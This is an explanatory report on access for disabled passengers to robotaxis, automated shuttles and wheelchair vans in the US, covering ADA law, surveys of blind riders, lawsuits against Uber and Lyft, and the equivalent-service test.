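# Access for disabled people to automated vehicles, shuttles and other automated city services

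## What a driver does for disabled passengers, and what automation removes

An automated vehicle is one whose software does the driving, with or without a person on board to take over. Companies already carry the public in such vehicles in some US cities, and transit agencies have tried them as small buses. Disabled people have heard for years that they stand to gain, because someone who cannot drive could still use a car. In 2012, Google released a video of its automated car taking a blind man to a taco shop and to his dry cleaner (Riggs and Pande, 2021, *Gaps and Opportunities in Accessibility Policy for Autonomous Vehicles*).

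Besides driving, bus and taxi drivers lower ramps, strap wheelchairs to the floor, tell blind passengers which stop they have reached, and notice when someone is having a seizure. Without a driver, each of these jobs falls to a machine, an employee elsewhere or the passenger, and sometimes nobody does it.

Access means being able to reach what one needs, such as a job, a clinic or a friend's wedding. Equity is about how access is distributed. More access does not guarantee more equity. Suppose a city gains a thousand robotaxis (automated cars with no driver inside, hired by app for a single trip), and none of them can carry a power wheelchair. Most residents can now reach more places, but power-wheelchair users cannot, so the gap between them widens. Whether that gap is unjust depends on one's theory of fairness.

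### Who the passengers are

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Anniversary of Americans With Disabilities Act* (2026) counts 45.8 million Americans with a disability of any kind in 2024, or 13.7 percent of people living outside institutions. Fewer have trouble travelling. The latest official figures on travel difficulty come from a 2022 household survey, analysed in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Travel Patterns of American Adults with Disabilities* (2026). Some 18.6 million people aged five and over, or 6.1 percent, reported a "condition or handicap that makes it difficult to travel outside of the home". The share rises with age, to 34.5 percent of people aged 81 and over. On the day of the survey, 40.2 percent of working-age people with such a disability made no trips, compared with 21.2 percent of those without one.

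These numbers are rough. The same survey gave 25.5 million in 2017, and the bureau has no clear explanation for the drop among people over 50. The National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, notes in *Ground Transportation for People with Mobility Disabilities 2025* (2025) that the 2022 sample was also the smallest in the survey's history.

*Automated Passenger Services* (Knightley and Avis, 2024) reports that Britain had about 16 million disabled people in 2021/22, 24 percent of the population, and that they make 25 percent fewer trips than other adults. The 16 million includes people with every kind of disability, so the comparable figure is the census count.

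Nearly half of Americans with travel-limiting disabilities use some device. Canes are the most common, at 28.9 percent, followed by walkers or crutches at 20.1 percent. Manual wheelchairs and scooters account for 9.4 percent and motorized ones for 8.8 percent. The motorized share would be roughly 1.6 million people. *Free-Will vs Free-Wheel* (Noyce, Olejniczak and colleagues, 2025) puts all US wheelchair users at around 4 million, somewhat more than the survey implies, possibly because the survey leaves out nursing homes.

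Disabled passengers need different things from a vehicle. Someone with a folding wheelchair who can move to a car seat can use an ordinary car, as long as the chair goes in the trunk. A power wheelchair does not fold, and its user generally stays in it, so they need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV), which has a ramp or lift and a way to secure the chair. People who walk with difficulty can board most vehicles but may want a low step, an arm to hold, and time to sit down before the vehicle moves. Blind and low-vision passengers need to find the vehicle and its door, and then to know where they are during the trip. Deaf passengers need to see any information that other passengers hear. A person with a cognitive disability may manage a familiar trip but be lost when the route changes. Older people often belong to more than one of these groups.

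Researchers have studied some disabilities more than others. Riggs and Pande reviewed a University of Michigan collection of 66 studies relevant to automated shuttles, nearly all conducted on conventional transit. The collection had substantial research on wheelchair use and walking difficulties, little on cognitive disability, and none on how deaf passengers book, board, ride or get off.

An impairment is part of a person's body or mind, such as being unable to walk or see, while a barrier is part of the surroundings and has usually been designed by somebody. Noyce and colleagues trace this idea through several decades of rehabilitation research, including a 1991 model from the US Institute of Medicine that defined disability as a product of the person and the environment together. They give the example of an 80-year-old woman with a spinal cord injury facing a path with a six-degree slope.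 She may be unable to get up it in a manual wheelchair but can in a power wheelchair, although her impairment is the same. By the same reasoning, when a power-wheelchair user cannot board a robotaxi, the barrier is the design of its floor and doors.

### The travel chain, step by step

A problem at any stage can spoil a trip. Riggs and Pande identify seven stages: planning and booking, getting to the pick-up point, waiting there, boarding, riding, getting off, and going on to the final destination. Knightley and Avis, working for the British government, listed 66 tasks that drivers of buses, coaches and private hire cars do apart from driving. Of these, 38 concern safety or physical access, and boarding is the busiest moment. They judged that technology could take over 24 of the tasks fairly easily and 21 with more work. They thought 15 would be challenging to replace, and they found no adequate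 substitute at present for the other six. The ratings are their own judgement, informed by the literature, two roundtables and ten interviews, and they acknowledge that other analysts might judge differently.

Their study did not cover booking, but staff matter there too. A telephone dispatcher can take a booking from someone without a smartphone and ask whether a caller's wheelchair folds. One government official told Knightley and Avis that smartphone ownership is generally low among disabled people, especially those with learning disabilities. A single step at the destination can also stop a wheelchair user from completing the trip, and Noyce and colleagues found that ordinary maps omit such obstacles.

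Next, the passenger and the vehicle have to find each other. A taxi driver can get out, call a name and walk a blind passenger to the car. A bus driver can tell that someone at the stop wants to board even if that person cannot raise an arm or see the bus coming. An automated bus could halt at every stop, which would solve most of this problem but make trips slower. Pickup is harder for a car that collects people anywhere along a street. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes that blind riders may need sound or vibration to guide them to the door. It also gives the example of a car that parks beside a curb ramp for a wheelchair user but does not detect that construction equipment is blocking the ramp. A driver would see the equipment and pull forward.

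At the door, the driver lowers the ramp or "kneels" the bus by lowering its suspension towards the curb. Knightley and Avis rate this as one of the easy tasks to automate, since automatic ramps exist. That looks generous, because officials told them that such ramps are prone to failure in practice. A ramp also needs a stretch of curb free of trash cans and street furniture, and fitting one to a private hire car would mean changing the car's design. They found no substitute for a driver who takes a passenger's crutches, helps the person into the seat and stows the crutches within reach. How much of this help a driver is expected to give depends on the service. Under guidance for US shuttle operators in METRO Magazine, drivers must help with ramps, lifts and straps but should not lift anyone. Drivers of paratransit, the booked door-to-door or curb-to-curb service for people who cannot use ordinary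 buses and trains, do physically help people in and out, according to the National Academies' *Bus Operator Workforce Management* (2023).

The next task is to secure the wheelchair and its occupant. Securement fixes the wheelchair to the vehicle floor so that it stays in place during braking or a crash, while the occupant restraint is a separate belt that holds the person. On most buses the driver fastens both by hand, and many wheelchair users cannot reach the straps themselves. Knightley and Avis list this among the challenging tasks, with automatic docking devices at an early stage of development. Part of the difficulty is that a person or system must confirm to the passenger that the wheelchair is secure.

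The driver's last look in the mirror before pulling away is even harder to replace. It protects the passenger with a cane who has not yet sat down. A camera system could in principle make this check, but it would need a threshold for how steady a passenger must be, and people who have walked unevenly all their lives do not easily fit one. Knightley and Avis raise a related worry about cameras that screen passengers for drunkenness, because an unsteady gait and slurred speech are also signs of some disabilities. A human driver can make that mistake too, but the passenger can explain their disability to the driver.

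During the ride, much of the driver's work is giving passengers information. Recorded announcements for blind passengers and screens for deaf ones often do this more dependably than a busy driver. But when a road closure takes the bus off its route, an anxious passenger or one with a learning disability may need a person to explain what is happening and what to do next. Drivers also deal with medical emergencies, manage evacuations and discourage harassment by being there. Software may recognize a collapse, but a less obvious emergency, such as a stroke in someone who is sitting still, is easier to miss.

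When a passenger gets off, the driver repeats the work of boarding and also judges whether the passenger can get anywhere from that spot. A good driver will not leave a wheelchair user on a verge with no path. The passenger still has to get from the vehicle to a door, and a blind passenger may depend on being pointed in the right direction or on a taxi driver who walks along. Riggs and Pande note that the Michigan collection does not adequately cover the stretches before and after the ride. A robotaxi passenger may have no help on those stretches.

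An automated service should be compared with the help drivers actually give, which is sometimes poor. The National Council on Disability cites a survey of 4,161 disabled people about public transport in which 30.2 percent reported drivers who failed to call out stops and 26.7 percent complained of drivers' attitudes. Among wheelchair users, 15.4 percent had been unable to get their chairs secured. In the research behind *Analysis Of The Public Transport Bus Operator As A Direct User*, wheelchair users who tried an automated securement system preferred it to manual ones, largely because it gave them independence and partly because they did not have a poorly trained stranger leaning over them.

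### Vehicles with staff and vehicles without

Automated services differ widely in how much of this help they keep. A robotaxi has no staff on board. An employee at a remote center can talk to the passenger through a loudspeaker, answer questions and call an ambulance, but cannot fasten a strap.

An automated shuttle is a van or small bus that carries passengers between set stops, on a route or on request. Most of what matters to a disabled passenger depends on whether the shuttle has an on-board operator, an employee who rides along to take over the driving and to help. The shuttle that Riggs and Pande examined, a project of the transit authority in Santa Clara County, California, had a ramp and automatic stop announcements, but it still relied on an operator to line the vehicle up with the curb and to secure wheelchairs by hand. An operator can provide nearly all the help a bus driver does.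 If the shuttle runs without one, passengers have only its equipment, which may be just a ramp and stop announcements.

Some disabled people think the best option is to automate the driving but keep an employee on board. Participants in TRL's *The impact of automated transport on disabled people* expected that staff who didn't have to drive could give passengers more attention. Traffic21, a transport institute at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks it highly likely that buses and vans will still need skilled operators, in part because someone has to support the passengers. That forecast is about what good service requires, and a company that automates to save on wages has a reason to remove the staff anyway.

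### What US law requires

The main statute is the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), which bars disability discrimination. Public transit agencies must make their buses and trains accessible and provide paratransit for people who cannot use their fixed routes. Private taxi firms have fewer duties. A firm that buys vans must buy accessible ones unless it can show that it gives wheelchair users an equivalent service, which broadly means one that matches its ordinary service in respects such as waiting time and fare. A firm that buys only cars "need never obtain an accessible vehicle", according to the official commentary on the federal regulation. Ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft, which let people book trips with human drivers by app, arrived decades after the act, and the regulation contains no accessibility requirements written for them. Some states and cities have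 added their own rules, while some states, including Florida, have stopped their cities from doing so.

### Where wheelchair users stand now

As a result, service is uneven and has large gaps. The National Council on Disability reports that Uber and Lyft have 80 percent or more of the market that taxis once held, but offer wheelchair-accessible vehicles in only about ten US cities. These gaps tend to be hard to see in official statistics. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics found that 22.6 percent of working-age people with travel-limiting disabilities had used ride-hailing in the past month, compared with 20.3 percent of other working-age people. The council infers that these disabled riders can get into an ordinary car, which is hard to dispute when so few cities have accessible vehicles. In the survey, the most common way of coping after travelling less was asking others for a ride,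 which is of little use to wheelchair users who need a ramp if their friends do not own a van with one.

Paratransit fills some of the gap, but riders usually have to book a day ahead, and a trip can take hours. One disabled resident of Washington State who relied on local public transport needed seven and a half hours door to door for a 90-minute meeting 20 minutes from home. In Nassau County, New York, a commuter whose van had broken down tried a taxi firm, paratransit and Uber without success, then paid a medical transport company $90 for a ride of about four miles.

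John Morris, a travel writer and triple amputee who uses a power wheelchair, told the National Council on Disability in August 2025 that the one accessible taxi did not come for him after a wedding reception in Jacksonville, Florida. He rolled as far as his battery would take him and spent the night at a gas station. His testimony accompanies the *NCD letter to DOT OCR on WAV ground transportation* (2026), in which the council asks the US Department of Transportation to require taxi, ride-hailing and robotaxi companies to make a share of their vehicles accessible.

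The council fears that robotaxis will repeat the history of ride-hailing. As taxi drivers went over to Uber and Lyft, many of the accessible taxis went off the road, so wheelchair users, who had gained nothing from the new service, lost part of the old one. Morris found no wheelchair taxis left in Atlanta, where he watched three or four Waymo robotaxis drive past his hotel while he worked out a route by public transport. None of the automated-vehicle companies that the council interviewed for its 2025 report planned to design or build a wheelchair-accessible model, but at least one company has since announced such a plan. In July 2026 PCWPlus reported, in *Kerekesszékeseknek készít önvezető autót a Tesla*, that Tesla was developing an automated vehicle in Texas designed from the start for passengers who stay in their wheelchairs. The company's policy adviser gave no date.

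## Blind riders and robotaxis in US cities

For many blind people, the main attraction of a robotaxi is that it has no driver who can refuse them. In *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), Claire Stanley, a director of advocacy at the American Council of the Blind who uses a guide dog, describes a recent attempt to get a ride through a ride-hailing app. She has a little vision and noticed a car go past without stopping, just as her phone announced that the app was looking for a new driver.

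### How often drivers refuse

Brady and colleagues surveyed blind and low-vision people online in 2023 and 2024. According to Kagan-Kans, 73 percent of the ride-hailing users with guide dogs reported dropped trips, as did nearly half of those who travel with a cane or a sighted guide. The 73 percent is a share of people, so it does not show how many trips were dropped. The gap of roughly 25 points between the two groups is probably a better measure of the dog's effect, because drivers also cancel on sighted passengers and Kagan-Kans gives no figure for them. Kagan-Kans also does not say how the researchers found their respondents, and people with a grievance are more likely to fill in a survey about it.

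In a second survey, by the guide-dog school Guide Dogs for the Blind, more than 83 percent of 185 handlers in the United States and Canada said that drivers had refused them. The sample is clearer than the first survey's because the school surveyed its own graduates, all guide-dog users, in January and February 2023, according to its *Rideshare* page. As with the first survey, the results may be skewed, because those who answered may have been refused more often than those who didn't. The only figures for refusals per trip are personal estimates. Olivia Norman, another guide-dog user, told a hearing in Washington, D.C., in July 2026 that Uber and Lyft drivers refuse her about half the time.

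Even a much lower refusal rate would change how a person lives, because passengers never know which trip will be refused. Stanley (2025), in *I am blind. Self-driving cars like Waymo give people like me independence*, calls refusals "a weekly, if not daily, indignity" and describes the anxiety of not knowing whether a driver will accept her. The American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) cites the foundation's earlier research with Guide Dogs for the Blind, in which some handlers expected to go without a dog after their current one retires. Guide-dog users are a minority of blind adults, though, so an account of robotaxis that covers only guide dogs leaves out most blind passengers.

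### The suits against Uber and Lyft

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires ride-hailing companies to carry service animals, meaning dogs trained to do a task related to a person's disability. Blind passengers won a nationwide settlement with Uber over this requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies*. Drivers still refused to carry service dogs after the settlement. In October 2024, members of the National Federation of the Blind protested outside the San Francisco headquarters of Uber and Lyft, and they kept sending complaints to the federal government, according to the federation's *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million*.

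The Justice Department sued Uber in September 2025, seeking $125 million for people who had complained to the company or the department about discrimination. According to the Miami Herald, government lawyers say that Uber drivers refused one of the passengers, a blind woman from Garland, Texas, 12 times between April 2025, when she got a new guide dog, and the filing of the suit. Some of the refusals left her waiting outside in temperatures above 110 degrees, and drivers asked her to muzzle the dog or put it in the trunk.

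An Uber spokesperson, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), said that the company takes "decisive action" when it confirms a violation and may permanently close the driver's account. Uber has also added an optional setting that lets passengers tell the driver about a service animal in advance, but this can lead the driver to refuse the ride. Mississippi State University's *Ride Hailing Services* (2025), a guide for blind passengers, recommends a profile photo with the cane or dog so that the driver knows whom to look for, but warns that some drivers may refuse once they find out. According to the government, refusals continued after Uber introduced the setting.

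Uber asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it is a technology company and not a transportation business, that the government had described only scattered incidents among a very large number of drivers, and that it is not responsible for what those drivers do. Magistrate Judge Sallie Kim rejected all three arguments in March 2026. She wrote in the *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that every court to consider the first argument had "soundly rejected" it. On the second, the government must show that discrimination was Uber's regular practice, but there is no minimum number of incidents, and the experiences of 17 people were enough to let the case proceed. A judge must assume at this stage that the government's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

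The case is still open, and Kim has set a jury trial for February 2028. A settlement conference in August 2026 failed after nearly eight hours, according to the court docket that accompanies Pollard's case summary, *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2025). Afterward, the two sides planned to discuss how to run a trial with so many possible victims.

In November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) brought a similar suit against Lyft, which seeks $53 million and accuses the company of charging cancellation fees to passengers whom its drivers had unlawfully refused. According to Law360's *DOJ Says Lyft Drivers 'Insult And Demean' Disabled Riders*, one of those passengers is David Tatel, a former federal appeals judge whom drivers twice refused because of his guide dog.

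A robotaxi company would struggle to use Uber's third argument because it has no independent driver to blame. If its cars leave blind passengers in the wrong place, the fault lies with its own software, maps or staff.

### What riders gain

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had blind passengers in mind early. In 2015, Steve Mahan, a former head of the Santa Clara Valley Blind Center, became the first passenger to ride in one of its cars on public roads with no safety driver. Riders today talk about guide dogs, but also about being alone. Sarah Funes, of South San Francisco, who is partially blind and partially paralysed, says in The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026) that she likes not having to talk to another person. Anna Zivarts, a low-vision writer who had expected to hate her first robotaxi ride, found it "profound" that she did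 not have to explain to anyone where she was going. Most sighted adults can have this privacy in their own cars, but taxis with drivers don't offer it, even when the driver is polite.

These accounts come from people who liked the service enough to speak up for it, and several of them work in advocacy. Some of the praise was published by the company itself. When Waymo opened to everyone in Houston in August 2026, Waymo (2026) quoted an officer of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcoming a driver "happy to welcome us and our guide dogs". Blind organisations have backed Waymo's permit in California, and blind witnesses asked the D.C. Council in July 2026 to allow robotaxis. A survey would need to include people with no particular reason to praise the cars to show how common this enthusiasm is.

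### The American Foundation for the Blind's survey

*Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) reports a survey for the American Foundation for the Blind that 1,735 US adults completed between July and mid-October 2025. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or chronic health condition, and about 360, or 21 percent of the whole sample, were blind or had low vision. The report does not explain how respondents were recruited, and the sample was 63 percent women and better educated than the US population, so its percentages may not represent blind Americans as a whole.

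The survey asked all respondents how important it is for companies to develop automated vehicles. Among blind and low-vision respondents, 47 percent answered "extremely important", compared with 12 percent of sighted ones. Including those who answered "somewhat important" raises the figures to 74 and 41 percent. Blind people were the only disability group whose views differed markedly from those of non-disabled people. Whether people drive probably explains much of this difference. About 83 percent of the blind respondents did not drive, and across the whole sample 37 percent of non-drivers chose "extremely important", compared with 11 percent of drivers.

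Only 165 respondents had ever ridden in an automated vehicle, and 35 of those were blind or had low vision. Of these 35 riders, 49 percent (about 17 people) said the experience had been fully accessible to them, compared with 75 percent of sighted riders and 75 percent of non-disabled riders. The difference between blind or low-vision riders and sighted riders is statistically significant, but with only 35 people, the 49 percent could easily be off by 15 points or more in either direction. The other 51 percent may include people who were unsure, since the survey allowed that answer as well as no.

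Blind respondents were the group keenest on automated vehicles and also the group that found them least accessible, but most of those who were keen had never ridden in one. Around 170 blind respondents called the technology extremely important, and at most 35 of them can have been riders, so the first figure mainly measures hope. People also judge importance and accessibility by different standards. When asked about importance, they compare the technology with their alternatives, which are often not very good for someone who cannot drive and whose taxi may pull away when the driver sees a dog. When asked whether a ride was *fully* accessible, they compare it with a ride in which nothing went wrong. Someone dropped at the wrong corner could answer no and still book another robotaxi the next day. Kagan-Kans describes blind riders as "less satisfied", which slightly overstates the finding, since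 the survey asked them about accessibility, not satisfaction.

The sample is limited evidence about robotaxis for two reasons. About 56 percent of the riders had used a Waymo, but 41 percent had ridden in a self-driving Tesla, and some of those may have been private cars with a person at the wheel. A friend in the driver's seat solves many of the problems that a blind robotaxi passenger has. Also, everyone who answered the accessibility question had managed to get into the car. Only nine of the 159 respondents with physical disabilities had ridden in an automated vehicle, so the 65 percent of disabled riders who called their ride fully accessible is weak evidence about access for people who cannot board.

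The respondents did not want robotaxis to replace buses and trains. Among disabled respondents, 92 percent called good public transport extremely important, and almost all blind respondents supported it.

### Where a blind rider still gets stuck

The first difficulty is finding the car. A sighted passenger can check the license plate or look for the roof sensors, but a blind passenger has to pick one quiet car out of a row of others, sometimes from the far side of a parked van. One blind rider told Heydarian and colleagues of wanting a sound to help find the vehicle. In mid-2024, Waymo's help page already listed an app button that briefly honks the horn and a melody that the car can play. iPhone users could also get walking directions to the car through speech and vibration. The rider may have been in another company's car or may not have known about the sounds. A melody seems the better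 signal because any car can honk, but the passenger has to be close enough to hear either one over the traffic. If neither works, the passenger can call a support employee.

Getting out in the right place seems to be even harder. One rider wrote in the survey that cars had left them "nowhere near my actual destination" too often to count, and that feedback to the company had changed nothing. Another explained that the app asked for the destination as a pin on a map, so a rider who couldn't place the pin had to accept whatever spot the car chose. An error of a block delays a sighted passenger by a minute or two but, as the American Foundation for the Blind told the D.C. Council, it can leave a blind passenger with no idea where they are in relation to the door.

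According to Mississippi State University, human drivers do not have to help a passenger to or from the car, and the companies' pickup and drop-off points may be well away from an entrance. But a passenger can ask a driver where the entrance is, and most will answer. In place of a driver, Waymo offered an app function that gives directions to the final destination, a support line, and a setting called "Minimize walking time". The setting makes the car pull up on the passenger's side of the street, so a blind person does not have to cross, but Waymo warned that a walk of a few minutes might remain. That walk may be fine for someone with a cane and a familiar route, but it could be the hardest part of a trip to a large hospital.

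Opening the door is a separate danger, because a passenger who cannot see the cycle lane cannot check that it is clear. In a car with a driver, the driver can check the mirror and tell the passenger when it is safe. One blind rider in the survey asked for "some way of ensuring it was safe to get out".

Inside the car, the obstacle is usually a touchscreen. It has no edges to feel for, so without a screen reader (software that speaks what is displayed), a blind passenger cannot tell where to press. One rider in the survey mentioned onboard screens they couldn't use at all. Waymo relies on the passenger's own phone, whose screen reader works with the app, and offers an optional audio guide that points out the buttons in the car. This is sensible for ordinary controls, but passengers should not have to find a phone to open a door in an emergency, so the foundation asks for accessible door releases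 and call buttons as well as accessible apps. For deafblind passengers, who can use neither sounds nor text on a screen, the phone may be the main way to reach an operator, since it can be set up for its owner.

Braille suits a robotaxi's emergency controls well because they are few and fixed in place. At the National Federation of the Blind's convention in Austin in July 2026, Tesla demonstrated its Cybercab, which has braille on the door-unlock and emergency-stop buttons and floor space for a large guide dog. These details come from 新浪汽车's *马斯克：特斯拉网约车要确保满足盲人出行需求！* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Tesla's own post, so they describe the demonstration rather than everyday passenger service. Braille also helps only people who can read it, and many who lose their sight late in life never learn.

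When a robotaxi stops unexpectedly, a sighted passenger can look outside for the reason, but a blind passenger alone in the car has to guess whether it is at a red light, has broken down, or has arrived and they should get out. The Disability Visibility Project's *Robotaxis Won't Get Us There* (2023) made it a condition of acceptable service that passengers be told what is happening and why during a delay or detour. Waymo's audio guide announced turns and "important events", but that phrase leaves unclear how much it explained. Too much speech is also tiresome, especially for somebody trying to listen to the street.

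### Experiments on spoken and tactile information

To help find the right amount of spoken and other audio information for passengers, Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, showed 35 people, 12 of them visually impaired, three videos of a simulated ride through a fictional city and out along a highway. The first had only safety-relevant information, such as a sound when the car started or stopped. In the second, a voice also explained the car's maneuvers and its progress along the route. When an accident blocked the road, the voice explained that the car would wait for the oncoming lane to clear. In the third, the voice also pointed out two statues along the way and, on arrival, described what lay on each side of the car and where it was possible to get out.

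Participants trusted the car more and had a better experience when they heard more than the bare minimum. They also tended to feel safer, though this result was weaker. Most of the improvement came between the first video and the second, and the visually impaired participants often preferred the second to the third. On this evidence, explaining a stop is worth the extra speech, but a running commentary may not be.

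Passengers may still need a description of the place where they get out. Colley and colleagues added that description and the sightseeing in the same step, so a participant who found the statues tedious would mark down the whole video. The researchers added information in layers because testing every combination would have made the study too long. Participants also watched at home and did not have to step out of a car, which is the only point when a description of the curb becomes really useful.

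In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind and low-vision Australians along a real road in a people carrier, in groups of up to three. Their average age was 56, and seven were totally blind. A human driver stood in for the software and did not speak to them. Afterwards, in a laboratory, the participants handled objects that imitated six kinds of touch signal, including vibration from a small motor, heat from a pad and the pull between two magnets, and discussed whether a car should use anything similar.

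Participants preferred voice to touch, although designers have long regarded touch as promising for blind passengers. A buzz or a change of temperature is useful only to someone who knows what it means and how to respond, and participants often did not see what they would gain from it. Ma and colleagues review earlier experiments that also found limits to touch. In one, passengers had to work hard to memorize vibration patterns, and in another, adding touch to a voice interface brought no significant improvement on a navigation task. Touch may still be useful where speech fails, such as in a noisy street or for a deafblind passenger.

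The participants also began with what the researchers call "faith" in automated vehicles, though they wanted information during the ride before they would trust one. That faith may partly reflect a promotional video the researchers played them before the drive, in which the head of a blind organisation in San Francisco explains why she rides with Waymo. Only one of the 16 listed taxis or Uber among their main ways of getting around, and most relied on buses or on a partner, relative or support worker to drive them. They were therefore comparing the automated car with something other than the taxi and Uber rides that guide-dog users in US cities complain about.

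According to Ma and colleagues, how much a car should say depends on the passenger's dignity as well as their safety. Participants wanted to feel connected to their surroundings and in control of the trip, without constant speech that treated them as incapable. A human driver adjusts to a passenger's preferences after a minute of conversation. Blind passengers of Uber and Lyft have told other researchers that they like hearing about landmarks on the way and obstacles at the destination, and that they ask when the driver doesn't mention them. A car could similarly explain stops and detours unprompted and give other information on request.

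Neither experiment tested the walk to or from the car, the parts of the trip that blind riders complain about most. In *Dude, Where's My (Autonomous) Car?*, Brown, Coombs and colleagues (2025) have started to study what blind travelers need to know at those points, to work out how a system should describe them. Progress on these walks probably depends as much on accurate maps of entrances and the rules for stopping at the curb as on anything inside the car.

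### Fares and coverage

Blind riders also need to be able to afford the ride. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 36 percent of disabled riders said they could afford an automated ride whenever they wanted one, 42 percent said they could afford one every so often, and 22 percent said they could not afford another. The figures for non-disabled riders were 38, 49 and 14 percent. The sample had high rates of education and employment, so these disabled respondents were probably better off than most disabled people, and affordability is likely to be worse nationally.

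Robotaxi fares may rise. The Disability Visibility Project points out that ride-hailing also gave blind people more choices while investors were subsidizing it, and that Uber's average US fare then rose 83 percent between 2019 and 2022. Robotaxi companies don't have to pay drivers, but nothing obliges them to pass the savings on to passengers, and some riders in the survey already thought companies were charging tourist prices.

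Coverage also limits access, because the companies have concentrated on large cities. Many of these cities have decent public transport, while a blind person in a small town may have neither a bus nor a robotaxi. Several of the survey's respondents had used an automated vehicle while traveling but lived in places that had none.

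## Human-driven wheelchair vans beside robotaxis in California and Nevada

Blind passengers can board a robotaxi once they find it, which may be difficult, but people who cannot leave a power wheelchair cannot board the cars that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, run today. Waymo directs them to a van with a human driver, which they book through its app in some cities and by telephone in others. How well the van substitutes for a robotaxi depends on how long it takes to arrive, what it costs, and where and when it runs. US law has a test that compares services on these points, but companies have to pass it less often than one might expect.

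### Why the cars cannot carry an occupied wheelchair

Waymo installs its sensors and software in vehicles that other companies build, and it has long given this as the reason its robotaxis lack ramps. *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (Girnus, 2026) quotes a representative who said in 2022 that Waymo was "focused on building a driver, not a vehicle". In July 2026, another representative told a council committee in Washington, D.C., that the company had found no electric vehicle that was both fully wheelchair-accessible and suitable for its equipment.

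Making robotaxis wheelchair-accessible is a real engineering challenge. People in wheelchairs sit higher than people in car seats, so builders of accessible vans usually lower the floor, which gives more headroom and a gentler ramp. Electric vehicles carry their batteries in the floor, and Streetsblog points out that these get in the way of a ramp. Still, a company that buys robotaxis in large numbers has some influence over what manufacturers design.

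Zoox's robotaxi cannot take wheelchairs, even though the company designed it from scratch and left out the mirrors, windshield wipers and speedometer that a human driver would need. Cruise, another robotaxi company, was developing a wheelchair-accessible vehicle called the Origin. According to *Don't Keep Us Out of the Revolution!* (Heuser, 2024), the company halted that work after one of its ordinary robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023.

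### Booking a van

The steps for requesting a wheelchair-accessible vehicle through Waymo differ by city, according to the company's help center page *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, passengers turn on the option in the accessibility menu of their account settings, then choose a trip, review the details and request the ride in the app. They can call the driver if they need help before or during the pickup.

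In Phoenix, the app connects passengers to a support employee, who orders the van for them. In Las Vegas, Waymo gives passengers the phone numbers of three taxi firms, and they have to make the call themselves. The service is only for people aged 18 or over.

The drivers help passengers in and out and secure both the wheelchair and the person in it. They will not stay with a passenger for long outside the vehicle, for example to sign them in for a hospital appointment. Van passengers get help that no robotaxi offers, but they don't get the privacy that blind riders praise in robotaxis. They also still depend on how a human driver behaves, and the driver may, for example, cancel the trip.

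Waymo gives instructions for only these four places. It was running driverless services in 16 US metropolitan areas by September 2026, according to *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026).

### What Waymo does not publish

Waymo's help page does not list the vans' waiting times, operating hours, service area, fares or number of trips. A wheelchair user in Los Angeles cannot tell from it whether a van will be running at midnight or how long one usually takes to arrive.

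The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state, collects some figures on wheelchair-accessible rides. According to its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, companies running pilot services must report how many of these rides people requested and how many they received. They must also separate requests that failed because no vehicle was available from those the operator refused. Full commercial services such as Waymo's come under a different program with more detailed, trip-level reporting, the commission explains elsewhere. But companies can submit public versions of their reports with the parts they claim are confidential redacted, and Waymo did so for reports the commission posted up to early 2024.

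Figures for the robotaxis are easier to find. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles the state data, shows that Waymo received 3.9 million trip requests in California in the last quarter of 2025 and fulfilled 95.5 percent of them. This overall rate cannot show how wheelchair users fared. If one request in a thousand were for a van and all 3,900 of those requests failed, the rate would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

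Heuser describes the vans as "equivalent service", a term with a specific legal meaning. Without figures for wait times and fares, the public cannot check whether the vans meet that definition.

### The equivalent-service test

The test comes from federal regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act, in a text published by the Federal Transit Administration. It compares the service available to disabled people with the service that everyone else gets. For a taxi-like service, there are eight points of comparison:

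- response time, meaning how long the vehicle takes to come after a request;
- fares;
- the area served;
- hours and days of service;
- availability of information;
- the ability to make reservations;
- constraints on capacity or availability, such as having too few vehicles to meet requests;
- restrictions or priorities based on the purpose of the trip, such as accepting only medical trips.

The service must also take place in "the most integrated setting appropriate to the needs of the individual". Integration is harder to measure than wait times or fares. A van that passengers can share with their friends is more integrated than one that carries only disabled people, but it still separates wheelchair users from the service the public uses.

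None of the eight points sets a minimum standard. Under guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024), for example, a company whose van takes a week and a half to reach a non-disabled customer may take just as long to reach a disabled one. The test therefore measures equity rather than access, and a company could pass by making its service for non-disabled customers worse.

Under the guidance, a company must also consider how long the next customer who might need an accessible vehicle would wait, even if no such customer has ever called. A company therefore can't use a lack of requests to argue that wheelchair users don't want its service. They may have stopped asking because they expect to be turned down.

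### A worked example

Suppose a company runs robotaxis in a city and pays a contractor to run wheelchair vans alongside them. Under the regulation, a contracted service counts as the company's own, so the vans can help it comply. All the figures below are invented.

| Point of comparison | Robotaxi | Wheelchair van | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 6 minutes | 25 minutes | No |
| Fare for a three-mile trip | $14 | $14 | Yes |
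| Area | Whole city | Whole city | Yes |
| Hours | 24 hours, every day | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., every day | No |
| Information | Fare and arrival time in the app | Fare and arrival time in the app | Yes |
| Reservations | Immediate booking by app | Immediate booking by app | Yes |
| Capacity | 95 of 100 requests met | 80 of 100 requests met | No |
| Trip purpose | Any | Any | Yes |

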